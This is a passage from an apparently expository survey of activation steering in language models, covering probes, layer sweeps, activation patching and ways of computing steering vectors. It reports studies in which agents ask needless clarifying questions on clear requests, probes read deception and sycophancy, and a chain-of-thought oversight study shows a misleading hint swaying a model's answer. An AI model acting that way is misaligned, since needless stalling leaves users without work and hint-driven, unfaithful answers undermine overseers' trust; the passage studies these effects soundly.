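Length is easier to control. *AutoLexSteer* (2026), which compares lists of associated words, discards pairs of lists whose lengths differ by more than two tokens. It also discards pairs whose two lists a probe cannot reliably tell apart, and merges near-duplicates. These filters keep about 130 of every 500 pairs.

### A complete protocol

Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, combined several of these precautions in an experiment on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per position. Jalal-Kamali gave the model 100 requests, such as "Comfort a friend whose father just passed away". Llama gave a substantive answer to 58 of them and responded to the other 42 mostly by asking for clarification. Five other language models labelled each response, and the most common label was used.

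Jalal-Kamali recorded activations at every fourth layer, at the last token before the response, and trained a linear probe to predict from each recording whether the model would ask for clarification. With 8,192 numbers per recording and only 100 examples, a probe can fit any labels perfectly, even random ones. Jalal-Kamali therefore tested it on prompts left out of its training and compared its accuracy with 200 runs on shuffled labels. Accuracy rose from 63% at layer 0 to between 83% and 87% from layer 36 onwards, compared with 50% for chance.

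The 42 requests and the 58 requests have different wording, so these examples are not contrast pairs, and the probe might only detect that some requests are vague. To check this, Jalal-Kamali trained the same kind of probe on recordings from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a much smaller model that had not written any of the responses. That probe reached 72%, so a probe can predict the larger model's behaviour fairly well from the prompts alone, but the probe trained on the larger model's own activations did about 14 percentage points better.

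Jalal-Kamali computed the difference of means at layer 40 from half of the requests, scaled it to length 1, and tested the intervention on the other half by adding α times this vector at every token position. The activations at that layer have a median length of 12.1, so the longest vector added was about as long as a typical activation.

| Strength α | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
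| Requests for clarification | 0% | 4% | 16% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 86% |

The run at zero strength is a control, because the original responses came from a commercial hosting service whose software might behave differently from a local copy of the model. With nothing added, the local copy asked for clarification on 40% of the test requests, close to the original 42% across all requests, so the local setup does not explain the changes at other strengths.

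Deleting the direction at all layers reduced requests for clarification from 21 to 9 out of 50. When Jalal-Kamali swapped the halves and repeated the experiment, the requests fell from 23 to 5. Deleting a random direction instead left 19 and 23 requests, respectively. The two halves shared no examples, but their directions had a cosine similarity of 0.82. The direction clearly influences the behaviour, but it may partly represent vagueness in the request, since strengthening a signal for vagueness would also make a model ask for clarification.

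### When the examples disagree

The two halves in that experiment gave nearly the same direction, but for other behaviours the individual differences can point in very different directions. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) studies this for 36 behaviours with the Llama 2 procedure described above, and Braun's thesis extends the work. The paper measures the model's score (logit) for the answer that matches the behaviour minus its score for the other answer, with and without steering. Steering raised this gap on average but lowered it for about a third of the test questions, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

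To test whether better examples would help, they varied three parts of the training prompts: an answer letter at the end, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples of it. At least one part must be present to create a contrast, which leaves seven combinations, or prompt types. They recorded activations at the answer letter if there was one, and otherwise at the last token of the prompt.

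The seven prompt types gave quite different vectors for the same behaviour, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. All of them worked on average and none was clearly best, but the effect went the wrong way on 29% to 43% of questions, depending on the prompt type. Behaviours that were hard to steer with one type tended to be hard with the others. Braun and colleagues conclude that reliability depends mainly on how the model represents the behaviour. Every test question used the answer-letter format, which may favour vectors from prompts in that format.

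The thesis traces the difference between behaviours to cancellation. Suppose that two pairs give the differences below, in a space of two dimensions.

| | Differences | Length of each | Average | Length of average | Cosine with average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that agree | (3, 1) and (3, −1) | 3.16 | (3, 0) | 3 | 0.95 |
| Pairs that disagree | (1, 3) and (1, −3) | 3.16 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.32 |

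The differences all have the same length, but those in the second row mostly cancel when averaged. The average then describes neither pair well, and adding it moves an activation only a small part of the way along either pair's difference.

*Directional agreement* is the average cosine similarity between the individual differences dᵢ and their mean s. If every difference has length L, it equals ‖s‖/L, because the dot products dᵢ · s average to ‖s‖². In the thesis, the individual differences were about twice as long as their mean for the most steerable behaviours (agreement of roughly 0.5) and more than four times as long for the least steerable (agreement below 0.25). The spread of lengths, relative to their average, was similar for all behaviours, so the gap arises because the individual differences point in more varied directions for the least steerable behaviours.

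Adding examples makes the average more stable but does not make the individual pairs agree more closely. With 150 pairs, most vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector from all 500, though this figure is raised by the 150 being part of the 500. Prompts with an instruction but no answer letter reached the same level after ten pairs for most behaviours, but they did not steer better. They probably reached it so quickly because every positive prompt for a behaviour contained the same instruction and every negative prompt the opposite one. Such wording is a confound that can make pairs agree closely by adding the same difference to each.

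### Predicting whether a vector will work

Braun and colleagues also measured how well the two classes separate. They projected every activation onto the line through the two class means and calculated

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²))

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the means of the projected classes and σ₊² and σ₋² their variances. A high d′ means that the classes hardly overlap. Across the 36 behaviours, higher d′ and higher directional agreement both went with larger steering effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way.

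In the thesis, classifiers separated the classes almost without overlap, even for behaviours on which steering works badly. This separation is weak evidence about the behaviours, because Braun trained and scored the classifiers on the same 1,000 activations. A linear classifier can separate almost any 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions, whatever their labels.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, repeated the comparison with six newer models and 38 datasets, using half of each dataset to build the vector and half to test it. Directional agreement correlated with steerability at 0.63 to 0.82, depending on the model. A signal-to-noise ratio, which divides the squared length of the mean difference by the variance within the classes, correlated slightly more strongly, at 0.69 to 0.82. The correlations remained strong after they controlled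 for the dataset or the layer. In artificial data with a known true direction, the ratio correlated at 0.91 with how closely the difference of means matched that direction. Correlations of 0.7 to 0.8 leave between a third and a half of the variation unexplained. Every test used multiple-choice questions.

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) found no such relationship in open-ended text. Across 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between separation and the strength of the trait in the steered text was −0.045. But Bas and Novak measured separation as the gap between the positive and negative examples, without dividing it by the spread within each group, so their result does not directly contradict the other two studies. It does mean that a large gap alone is a poor reason to expect success, and the better predictors still need testing on open-ended text.

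*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) uses a different predictor, a score for how closely a concept's activations line up with the model's output. Across 24 concept families, the score's correlation with the largest steering effect was between 0.86 and 0.91 in each of five models. Scores from Qwen-1.5B predicted the effects in Llama-8B almost as well, with a correlation of 0.85, so an experimenter could screen concepts on a small model before recording activations from a larger one.

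## Finding the layer where a change takes effect

A model with 80 layers offers 80 places to add a vector, and at many of them the vector may have no effect. Researchers often choose a layer by asking where the model "represents" a behaviour, but that question can mean three different things:

- At which layer can a probe read the property from the activations?
- At which layer does the model's decision form?
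- At which layer does a change to the activations alter the output?

The answers can lie many layers apart, and researchers measure each one differently.

### Reading every layer

To find where a property is readable, an experimenter trains one probe per layer and compares the probes on examples left out of training. A common score is the AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random example with the property above a random example without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained probes at all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Layer 12 scored highest for deception, but only slightly, since every layer from 11 to 20 scored at least 0.996.

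A probe can also score highly just because surface features of the prompt predict the label. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a request with a question. The probes were almost perfect from the middle layers onwards, but for one of the models, a classifier given only the words and other surface features of the prompt scored between 0.93 and 0.99.

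The *logit lens* follows the output as it forms. A transformer normally rescales the vector from its last layer and multiplies it by a matrix W_U to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens does the same to the vector xₗ from an earlier layer:

logitsₗ = W_U · norm(xₗ)

The result is the prediction the model would make if it skipped the remaining layers. The method needs no training, but it misses information that an early layer holds in a form W_U cannot convert into tokens.

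### Activation patching

*Activation patching* can show what causes the output, which the other two tools can't do because they don't change the network. The experimenter runs the model on two prompts, copies an activation from one run into the other at a chosen site, and runs the later layers from there.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, used patching to study how a misleading hint changes an answer. One of their questions asks what Pope Urban II's discussion of Jerusalem was about. DeepSeek-14B, an open-weight reasoning model, correctly chose pilgrimages. When the prompt added that a Stanford professor favoured the reconstruction of trade routes, the model chose that instead. The researchers copied activations from the run without the hint (the clean run) into the run with it. They measured the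 margin m, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the hinted one, and calculated the *restoration*:

R = (m_patched − m_hinted) / (m_clean − m_hinted)

A patch with no effect gives R = 0, and one that restores the full clean margin gives R = 1. Suppose the margin is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the hinted run and 1 after patching. Then R = 3/6 = 0.5, and the correct answer again scores higher than the hinted one. If the three margins are instead 1, −5 and −2, R is also 0.5, but the hinted answer still scores higher. Restoration therefore measures a shift in scores, which may or may not change the answer.

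The result also depends on how much of a layer's activations the experimenter replaces. If both prompts have the same number of tokens, replacing the activations at every position gives R = 1 at any layer, because the later part of the network receives exactly what it received in the clean run. Finding the layer where a change takes effect therefore requires a partial patch. At the last position, for example, patching before the first layer restores nothing if both prompts end in the same token, and patching after the last layer restores everything. The relevant information reaches that position in the layers where R rises.

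Li, Ma and colleagues ran seven patching tests, drawing on 48 questions that the model answered correctly without the hint and wrongly with it. In each test, they calculated how much higher the average restoration was on these changed questions than on control questions, where the hint had not changed the answer. A site that carries the hint's influence should restore more on the changed questions. The tests differed in their controls, the position patched and how the researchers chose the layers. Only a scan over six layers and 24 token positions gave a positive difference. The best of these 144 sites can score well by chance, and the difference turned negative when the researchers patched the selected sites and when they tested sites on questions not used to select them.

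The seven negative results are weaker evidence against a stable target than they may seem. The researchers limited R to values between 0 and 1, which hides differences at both ends, and its denominator varies between questions and can change sign. The hint's influence may be spread over many sites, or it may be in a compact site that the tests missed.

### Sweeping the intervention over all layers

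The direct way to find a layer where a change alters behaviour is to try every layer. In a *layer sweep*, the experimenter computes a vector at each layer, adds it to the activations there, scores the resulting text and keeps the layer with the best score. A fair test of that layer then uses new prompts. For a 64-layer model and 100 prompts, one sweep at a single strength requires generating 6,400 answers.

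A reliable shortcut would save most of this work. *From Geometry to Behavior* (Xu, 2026) compares one shortcut with full sweeps in 14 models, using a vector that makes a model explain things by analogy. The shortcut is to find the layer where the vector stops changing direction from one layer to the next, on the theory that the model has finished computing the concept by then. The table shows the seven instruction-tuned models, which were trained to follow requests.

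| Model | Number of layers | Best layer in the sweep | Layer from the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 9 | 20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 18 | 28 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 46 | 16 | 24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 11 | 19 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 28 | 18 | 24 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 48 | 24 | 32 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 64 | 25 | 46 |

In all 14 models, the shortcut picks a layer 3 to 25 layers later than the best one, although Xu describes the two as near each other. The gap of 25 means little because it comes from a Gemma model without instruction tuning that responded poorly to steering at every layer. The gaps of 6 to 21 layers in the table are stronger evidence against Xu's description, but they do not necessarily mean a large loss of effect, because neighbouring layers may work almost as well as the best one.

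### The argument from location to leverage

Many studies skip the sweep and intervene at the layer that a probe, the logit lens or a patching test picks out. The reasoning behind this choice has several steps:

1. A measurement links the behaviour to a particular layer and direction.
2. The later layers use what lies along that direction to produce the behaviour.
3. No other layer or position supplies the same information or makes up for its loss.
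4. A push that leaves the text coherent is large enough to overcome the model's preference for its original output.
5. So a push along that direction, at that layer, will change the behaviour.

A probe or the logit lens gives evidence only that a layer's activation contains the information. Patching also gives evidence about whether later layers use that activation, but it does not rule out copies of the information elsewhere in the network.

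The best-known early challenge came from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), which found that causal tracing does not indicate which layer's weights to edit to change a fact, such as the city where a landmark stands. *Causal tracing* is a form of patching that scrambles the name of the subject, then restores one activation at a time to see which ones bring the fact back. Researchers had used it to locate facts, and the layer with the largest effect seemed the natural one to edit. The paper suggests that an edit at one layer can override the information at another, earlier or later. Tracing was still informative about token positions. It highlighted the last token of the subject's name, where the editing method studied worked better on average than at other tokens.

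The argument can still be defended despite their result, because causal tracing finds where an old fact acts, while an edit inserts a new one. A fairer test would find where the network makes a decision and then intervene against that same decision.

### One wrong sign in a long calculation

Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, ran such a test on a single-token decision. In long calculations, language models sometimes write a minus where a plus belongs and then do the remaining arithmetic correctly. One such error led Qwen-2.5-72B to give 323 for a determinant of 83. The researchers collected wrong and correct signs from five models on two tasks, 4×4 determinants and integration by parts. They used 1,000 cases to choose layers and a direction, and kept 2,253 for testing. In each case, they replayed the model's own solution up to the token before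 the sign and measured the activations there.

They used the logit lens to track the written sign's lead, which is its logit minus the opposite sign's. The lead peaked in the last quarter of the network in 70–100% of clear errors, depending on the model and task. Correct signs usually formed just as late, so the late peak is common to writing signs in general. The exception was determinants in Gemma, where only 36% of correct signs peaked late.

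The direction came from the model's own output matrix:

d = W_U("−") − W_U("+")

The researchers adjusted d for the final rescaling step and gave it length 1. Moving an activation along d raises the score for minus relative to plus. In two late layers of each model, they changed the MLP output h to

h − α (h · d) d

As in Astra's edit of Qwen, any α above 1 reverses the part of h along d. The table shows how often α = 3, the strongest setting in the main test, reversed the sign in test cases where the model had wrongly written a minus.

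| Model | Clear determinant errors with a late peak | Signs reversed, determinants | Signs reversed, integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 72% | 17 of 41 | 15 of 28 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 95% | 39 of 114 | 39 of 56 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94% | 42 of 121 | 13 of 14 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 80% | 6 of 25 | 10 of 25 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 97% | 5 of 122 | 3 of 68 |

A random direction of matched size reversed only 1 of 923 signs, so the effect in the first four models depends on the direction. The most striking result is in Llama, where the edit reversed 13 of 14 signs, but this group is small and the result does not show that the edit corrects mistakes. On integration problems that Llama had solved correctly, the same edit reversed all 24 correct minus signs and none of the 46 correct plus signs, which shows that the direction represents "minus" rather than "wrong".

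Before scoring each model's test cases, Agarwal and colleagues recorded six predictions with numerical pass marks. Of the 29 predictions they scored, 23 passed. Four of the six failures were on Gemma, where the strongest layers in the test data differed from the ones they had chosen in advance. For Phi-4, they correctly predicted that the edit would reverse almost nothing.

Phi-4 settles on a sign as late as any model in the table, and the edit did have an effect there. On determinants, it reduced the wrong sign's lead by an average of 8.8 logits, more than in any other model. But in the first batch of determinant errors, the median lead was 17.8 logits, compared with roughly 5.5 to 7.5 in Gemma, Llama and Qwen. Removing about half of a lead that large still leaves the wrong sign ahead.

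The lead is also hard to remove because Phi-4 builds it redundantly. Fifteen MLP layers between layers 24 and 39 push towards the wrong sign in determinants, and the two edited layers supply only 19% of the push from MLP layers. Replacing the outputs of all fifteen with their averages lowered the lead by just 1.34 logits. A much stronger edit, with α = 12, did reverse 12 of 57 signs when applied to layer 37 alone.

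Redundancy matters as well as the size of the lead. The edit reversed 3 of Qwen's first ten integration errors but only 1 of 51 in Phi-4's first batch of determinant errors, even though Qwen's median lead on those ten, 17.3 logits, was close to Phi-4's on determinants. Ten cases are too few to separate the effect of redundancy from that of lead size with confidence.

The study shows that depth is not a reliable guide to how effective an edit will be, but depth describes location only coarsely. A peak in the last quarter of the network could reflect two important layers or fifteen. An experimenter can measure both the lead and each layer's direct contribution to it without intervening, and this fuller description might have helped to anticipate the Phi-4 result. Agarwal and colleagues propose a different predictor. They distinguish "stamp" layers, which push towards a minus sign regardless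 of what the model is writing, from "amplifier" layers, which strengthen whichever sign is ahead, and suggest that edits work more easily on stamps. Their own results fit this poorly. Llama's layer 79 is their clearest amplifier, but editing it together with layer 77 reversed 35% of the determinant errors, compared with 24% in Qwen, their clearest example of stamps.

At Llama's layer 79, patching in the average activation from correct solutions reversed 27 of 189 wrong signs. When the average included only correct solutions with the same written sign as the error, the number fell to 8. Much of the apparent repair therefore came from the mix of plus and minus signs in the solutions that were averaged.

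### When a readable property has no effect

In the sign study, the later layers responded to the chosen direction. Zavattari and colleagues, by contrast, found a property that a probe reads well but that seems to have almost no influence. They gave small tasks, such as sending the draft addressed to Sam, to agents, which are language models that choose actions. The agents often asked which draft the user meant, even when only one fitted the request. The researchers trained one set of probes to predict whether the agent would ask and another to read whether the request was really ambiguous. Both sets used the last token of the prompt.

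They then set the activation's component along the "will ask" direction to its average over cases where the model had acted. In a stronger version, they moved it past that average by the full difference between the asking and acting averages. They chose the layer on training cases and tested it on new ones.

| Model | Layer used | Questions turned into actions, milder change | Stronger change |
|---|---|---|---|
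| Qwen2.5-3B | 28 of 36 | 20% | 97% |
| gemma-2-2b | 21 of 26 | 12% | 83% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 21 of 32 | 20% | 72% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 22 of 40 | 16% | 95% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 22 of 40 | 75% | 100% |

Random directions changed no decisions at these layers, but the researchers tested them only with the milder procedure, which barely moves an activation along a random direction. The control therefore does not show what an equally large shift in a random direction would do.

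The probes could predict the decision at layers well before those where a change along their direction affected it. In Qwen, the stronger change had no effect at layers 12 and 20, but it turned 23% of questions into actions at layer 24 and 97% at layer 28. The effective layer ranged from 55% to 81% of the way through the network across models, so a layer number from one model is a poor guide to another.

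The sign edit had almost no effect on Phi-4, but in this study all 24 of the model's needless questions turned into actions. The earlier result is therefore due to the decision about signs, or to the way the researchers edited it, rather than to a general resistance to editing in Phi-4.

In every model except Phi-4, by contrast, the ambiguity probe showed that the request was clear even when the model went on to ask a needless question. Setting the activation to "clearly unambiguous" removed at most 1 of 74 needless questions in Qwen and none of 76 in gemma. *Representation Without Control* (2026) suggests that such a representation may be epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the computation without affecting its result. That explanation fits, but the edit changed only one direction at one token, and later layers might use information about ambiguity along another direction or at an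 earlier position.

A direction that predicts a property well can still be a poor one for steering the output. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to the directions in which a change has the largest effect on later layers. The probes' median accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, but steering with them improved substantially, especially in early and middle layers. Ordinary probes evidently relied partly on directions that help with prediction but have little influence on the output.

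The most effective layers for steering sometimes come before the most readable ones. Bajwa and Poesio found that high-stakes situations were most readable at layer 20 and sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, at layer 19, but the best block of layers for steering both was 6–10. The position of the edit may explain why their result differs from that of Zavattari and colleagues. Bajwa and Poesio edited activations at the tokens of a conversation and then asked the model a yes-or-no question about it, so later layers still had to carry the change to the answer through attention. Zavattari and colleagues edited the last token before the answer, so the change did not have to move between tokens. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) reports both orders among three models that process several kinds of media. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the best layer was 27 for probes and 20 for steering,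 while one of the other models showed the reverse order.

A change can also take effect and then disappear. In *Stories in Space* (2026), adding a probe's direction at layer 9, where the probes were close to their best, did not change the model's behaviour. Probes at later layers showed that the change had faded within a few layers. It lasted to the output only when the researchers added the direction at a range of layers.

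### Using a small push to predict a larger one

These results don't show whether anything short of a full test can predict where a push will work. Jing, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Memory Localization*, built 3,000 records from nine sets of quiz and reasoning questions. For each record, they fitted directions at two layers of Qwen3-1.7B-Base from statements of a desired answer and a competing one. They pushed along each direction at several strengths and measured the difference in log-probability between the two answers. They counted a push as effective if it moved this difference further than 95% of random pushes did, and as clean if it also caused no comparable damage on related or general questions.

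They then tried to predict the results of pushes at strengths 0.25 and 0.5 from three kinds of information. The baseline used the model's original answer preferences and details of the record, method and layer. To this they added static measurements of the activations, such as how well a direction separated the two sets of statements. Finally, they added the model's response to a push at strength 0.1. The table gives the average AUROC over eight outcomes, for 500 records in each of three models.

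| Information used | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3.5-2B | Ministral-3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.612 | 0.621 | 0.615 |
| With static measurements | 0.611 | 0.634 | 0.637 |
| With the small push as well | 0.828 | 0.805 | 0.801 |

The static measurements barely improved the forecasts, while the small push improved them a lot. This makes sense given the failures above, because a small push passes through all the later layers, so its result reflects whether they use the direction and whether other layers compensate.

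The forecasts cover pushes only up to five times as strong as the test, and a network's response can change direction at greater strengths, as in the two-unit example earlier. The effects were also modest. At layer 7 in the full study, the best method had an effective push in 13.1% of cases, compared with 9.5% for random directions. All of these outcomes are changes in answer probabilities. When Jing and colleagues let the models write freely, the pushes did not reliably turn wrong answers into right ones.

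An experimenter could shorten a layer sweep by trying a small push at every layer and running the full test only at the most responsive ones. The study covers only two layers per model, so it does not test whether this would find the best layer.

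## Computing a direction from examples or by training

After choosing a layer, an experimenter needs a vector to add there. One approach computes the vector using only recorded activations, summarising how examples with the behaviour differ from examples without it. The other trains the vector, starting from zeros and adjusting it by gradient descent until the steered model produces the desired text.

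### Three ways to summarise recorded activations

Suppose that N contrast pairs give activations hᵢ⁺ (with the behaviour) and hᵢ⁻ (without it), and let dᵢ = hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻. The *difference of means* is the average:

v = (1/N) Σ dᵢ

When examples do not come in pairs, the experimenter subtracts the average activation of one class from that of the other. This method has no settings to tune and gives the vector a length as well as a direction. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* used 50 positive and 50 negative samples per concept, while Turner and colleagues used a single pair.

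Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that this vector minimises the average squared distance between a steered negative activation and its positive partner:

E‖h⁺ − (h⁻ + v)‖²

The derivative with respect to v is −2E[h⁺ − h⁻ − v], which is zero when v is the mean difference. The theorem covers only distances between activations at one layer and leaves out the later layers, so it does not guarantee that the mean difference produces the largest change in behaviour.

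*Principal component analysis* (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. Zou and colleagues applied it to the differences dᵢ, hoping that the concept would be the largest source of variation. The result depends on whether the experimenter first subtracts the average difference, which is standard in PCA. Suppose two pairs have differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). Subtracting their average, (3, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the first component is (0, 1), at right angles to what the pairs have in common. Without the subtraction, the first component is (1, 0). Flipping the sign of a random half of the differences has a similar effect to skipping the subtraction, because their average is then close to zero. PCA also does not determine the vector's sign, so the experimenter has to check which way it steers.

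A linear *probe* gives a third vector. With labels yₖ of 1 or 0, the experimenter finds the weights w and the offset b that minimise

−Σ [yₖ log σ(w · hₖ + b) + (1 − yₖ) log(1 − σ(w · hₖ + b))]

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The steering vector is w, the direction that best separates the two classes. Its length depends on details of the training, so the experimenter has to rescale it.

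Im and Li compared these methods on seven behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat, and the difference of means had the highest accuracy on all seven. On refusal, it scored 90%, against 80% for the probe and 64% for PCA of the differences. Part of the gap may come from the vectors' lengths, because they scaled the PCA vectors to a length of 1 but left the difference of means at its original length, then multiplied every vector by at most 3.

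### Why a good probe can be a poor steering vector

A small example shows how the directions differ. Suppose four activations without a behaviour are (3, 3), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−3, −3), and the behaviour adds 4 to the first number and leaves the second unchanged. The difference of means is then (4, 0).

Within each class, the two numbers tend to rise and fall together. Their covariance matrix Σ has 5 on the diagonal and 4 elsewhere. A standard probe called the linear discriminant has the closed formula

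w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋) = (20/9, −16/9)

which points the same way as (5, −4). The second number contains nothing about the behaviour, but it shares most of its noise with the first, so subtracting some of it cancels noise. The score 5a₁ − 4a₂ is at most 9 without the behaviour and at least 11 with it, a perfect separation. The first number alone runs from −3 to 3 without the behaviour and from 1 to 7 with it, so the classes overlap.

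The next table compares two pushes that each raise the first number by 4.

| Without the behaviour | After adding (4, 0), the mean difference | After adding (4, −3.2), along the probe |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | (7, 3) | (7, −0.2) |
| (1, −1) | (5, −1) | (5, −4.2) |
| (−1, 1) | (3, 1) | (3, −2.2) |
| (−3, −3) | (1, −3) | (1, −6.2) |

Adding the mean difference turns every activation into its counterpart with the behaviour. As a side effect, the probe's push lowers the second number by 3.2, which takes most of the activations outside the range the network normally produces. If the later layers read the behaviour from the first number, the mean difference steers better, because a push of length 4 along it raises that number by 4, compared with 3.1 for a push of the same length along the probe. The first component of PCA on all eight activations is (0.85, 0.53), which errs in the opposite direction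 from the probe by tilting towards the shared noise.

The ranking reverses if the later layers cancel the noise as the probe does. If they respond to 5a₁ − 4a₂, moving the activation one unit along the probe raises that value by 6.4, compared with 5 along the mean difference. The recordings don't show how later layers use the activation, so they can't be used to determine which case applies.

In practice, the two directions may be closer than in this example. Im and Li point out that when training starts from weights near zero, the probe's first gradient step points roughly along the difference of means, and later steps turn the probe away from that direction. A briefly trained probe can therefore be a reasonable steering vector. Some methods combine probes with the difference of means. According to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Inference-Time Intervention, a method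 for making answers more truthful, selects attention heads by how accurately probes can read truthfulness from them. It then steers those heads along the difference of means between true and false examples.

### The smallest change that matches the averages

Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, arrive at the difference of means by a different route. They look for the smallest edit that gives the activations of one class, such as toxic text, the same average as those of another, such as harmless text. Once the averages are equal, no linear classifier can predict the class better than a constant guess. They consider every edit of the form Wh + b, where W is a matrix and b a vector, and minimise the average squared change. The solution leaves W as the identity matrix and adds

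b = μ_target − μ_source

A short argument explains why. Let δ be the change to one activation. Its average squared length splits into two parts:

E‖δ‖² = ‖E[δ]‖² + E‖δ − E[δ]‖²

The first part is fixed because the average change must equal the difference between the class averages. The second part is zero only if every activation receives the same shift.

This justifies shifting only the source class. Steering usually adds the vector to every input, which moves both averages equally and leaves the gap between them unchanged. In their toxicity experiment, Singh and colleagues therefore shift an activation only if it lies closer to the toxic average than to the harmless one.

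They also derive an edit that matches the spread of the two classes. In one dimension, with standard deviations σ_source and σ_target, it is

h → μ_target + (σ_target / σ_source)(h − μ_source)

If the source has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the target has mean 4 and standard deviation 2, an activation of 1 moves to 6, whereas adding only the difference in means would move it to 5.

To test both edits on gender bias, they trained classifiers to predict people's professions from a language model's activations on short biographies, then measured how much the rate of correct predictions differed between men and women. For toxicity, they steered GPT-2 Large as it generated text.

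| Measure | No edit | Shift only | Shift and spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender gap, GPT-2 | 0.168 | 0.094 | 0.070 |
| Gender gap, Llama 2-7B | 0.143 | 0.139 | 0.085 |
| Toxic continuations, GPT-2 Large | 25% | 16% | 9% |
| Perplexity of the continuations | 24.7 | 28.0 | 30.7 |

Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under a larger model, so the less toxic text was also somewhat less fluent. The plain shift barely reduced the gap in Llama, although it is optimal by the least-change criterion. Both experiments edited the network's final activations, which go straight to a linear classifier or to the output matrix. Activations in the middle of a network go through non-linear layers, which can still separate two classes when their averages match.

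*MidSteer* (2026) replaces one concept with another while minimising changes outside the part of the activation that carries the concept. This differs from making the least change needed to match one class's distribution to another's.

### Training a vector on the model's output

Training a vector takes the later layers into account. The experimenter freezes the weights, adds v at the chosen layer, and adjusts v by gradient descent. With the *language-modelling loss*, the training data are responses y to prompts x that show the desired behaviour, and the loss is

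L(v) = −Σᵢ log p_v(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

where p_v is the probability under the steered model. Each gradient passes back through the later layers, so it depends on how those layers respond to the activation. A drawback is that v can lower this loss by imitating anything the responses share, including their length and style. A *preference loss* reduces this problem by comparing a desired response with an undesired one.

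Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, use a preference loss because they found that mean differences can miss the target behaviour. One question in a dataset about wealth-seeking describes buried gold worth billions and asks whether to (A) keep it secretly or (B) tell the authorities. They made Llama 2-7B-Chat start its answer with (A) and added the mean-difference vector for wealth-seeking. The model then generated advice against keeping the gold. The activation at the letter A evidently did not represent an intention to argue for A. Averaging activations over complete responses might avoid this weakness of recording at answer letters.

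Their method, bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO), needs a question q, a complete response r_T that shows the target behaviour, and a response r_O that shows the opposite. It measures how much the vector favours the target, relative to the unmodified model's probabilities p:

Δ(v) = log [p_v(r_T | q) / p(r_T | q)] − log [p_v(r_O | q) / p(r_O | q)]

L(v) = −log σ(β Δ(v))

If v raises the log-probability of the target response by 6 and lowers that of the opposite response by 4, then Δ is 10, and with β = 0.1 the loss is 0.31, down from 0.69 at v = 0. About half of the training steps, chosen at random, add −v instead and swap the roles of the two responses. This trains v and −v to produce opposite behaviours.

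The experimenter still has to choose a layer and decide how long to train. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) used BiPO to make two Llama models either more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user. The researchers trained 32 vectors over 16 candidate layers, compared versions from three stages of training, and found that middle layers worked best.

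Because BiPO measures everything relative to the unmodified model, it encourages the steered model to stay close to the original. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, argue that this is a poor fit for unusual targets, such as mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming, which the original model would almost never do. Their alternative, Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), compares an ordinary response y with a response y_c that contains the concept, both under the steered model:

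Δ₊ = (β₊ / |y_c|) log p_v(y_c | x) − (1 / |y|) log p_v(y | x)

β₊ = max(log p(y | x) − log p(y_c | x), 1)

Dividing by the response lengths |y_c| and |y| keeps long responses from dominating. The weight β₊ is larger when the original model assigns the concept response a much lower probability than the ordinary one. Because this weight depends on the original model, "reference-free" is only partly accurate.

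For the reverse direction, RePS removes the concept instead of adding −v:

h → h − (max(0, h · v) / ‖v‖²) v

RePS then trains the model with this edit to prefer y. The asymmetry makes sense because a concept such as "mentions apple trees" can be absent but has no obvious opposite. Wu and colleagues also varied the strength of the added vector at random, which made training more stable. They used 72 pairs of responses per concept. RePS outperformed BiPO and the language-modelling loss on Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, but did not fully match prompting.

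### Trained edits beyond a single vector

A fixed vector makes the same change to every activation. Representation fine-tuning (ReFT) trains an edit that depends on the activation. Its best-known version, LoReFT, has the formula

h′ = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

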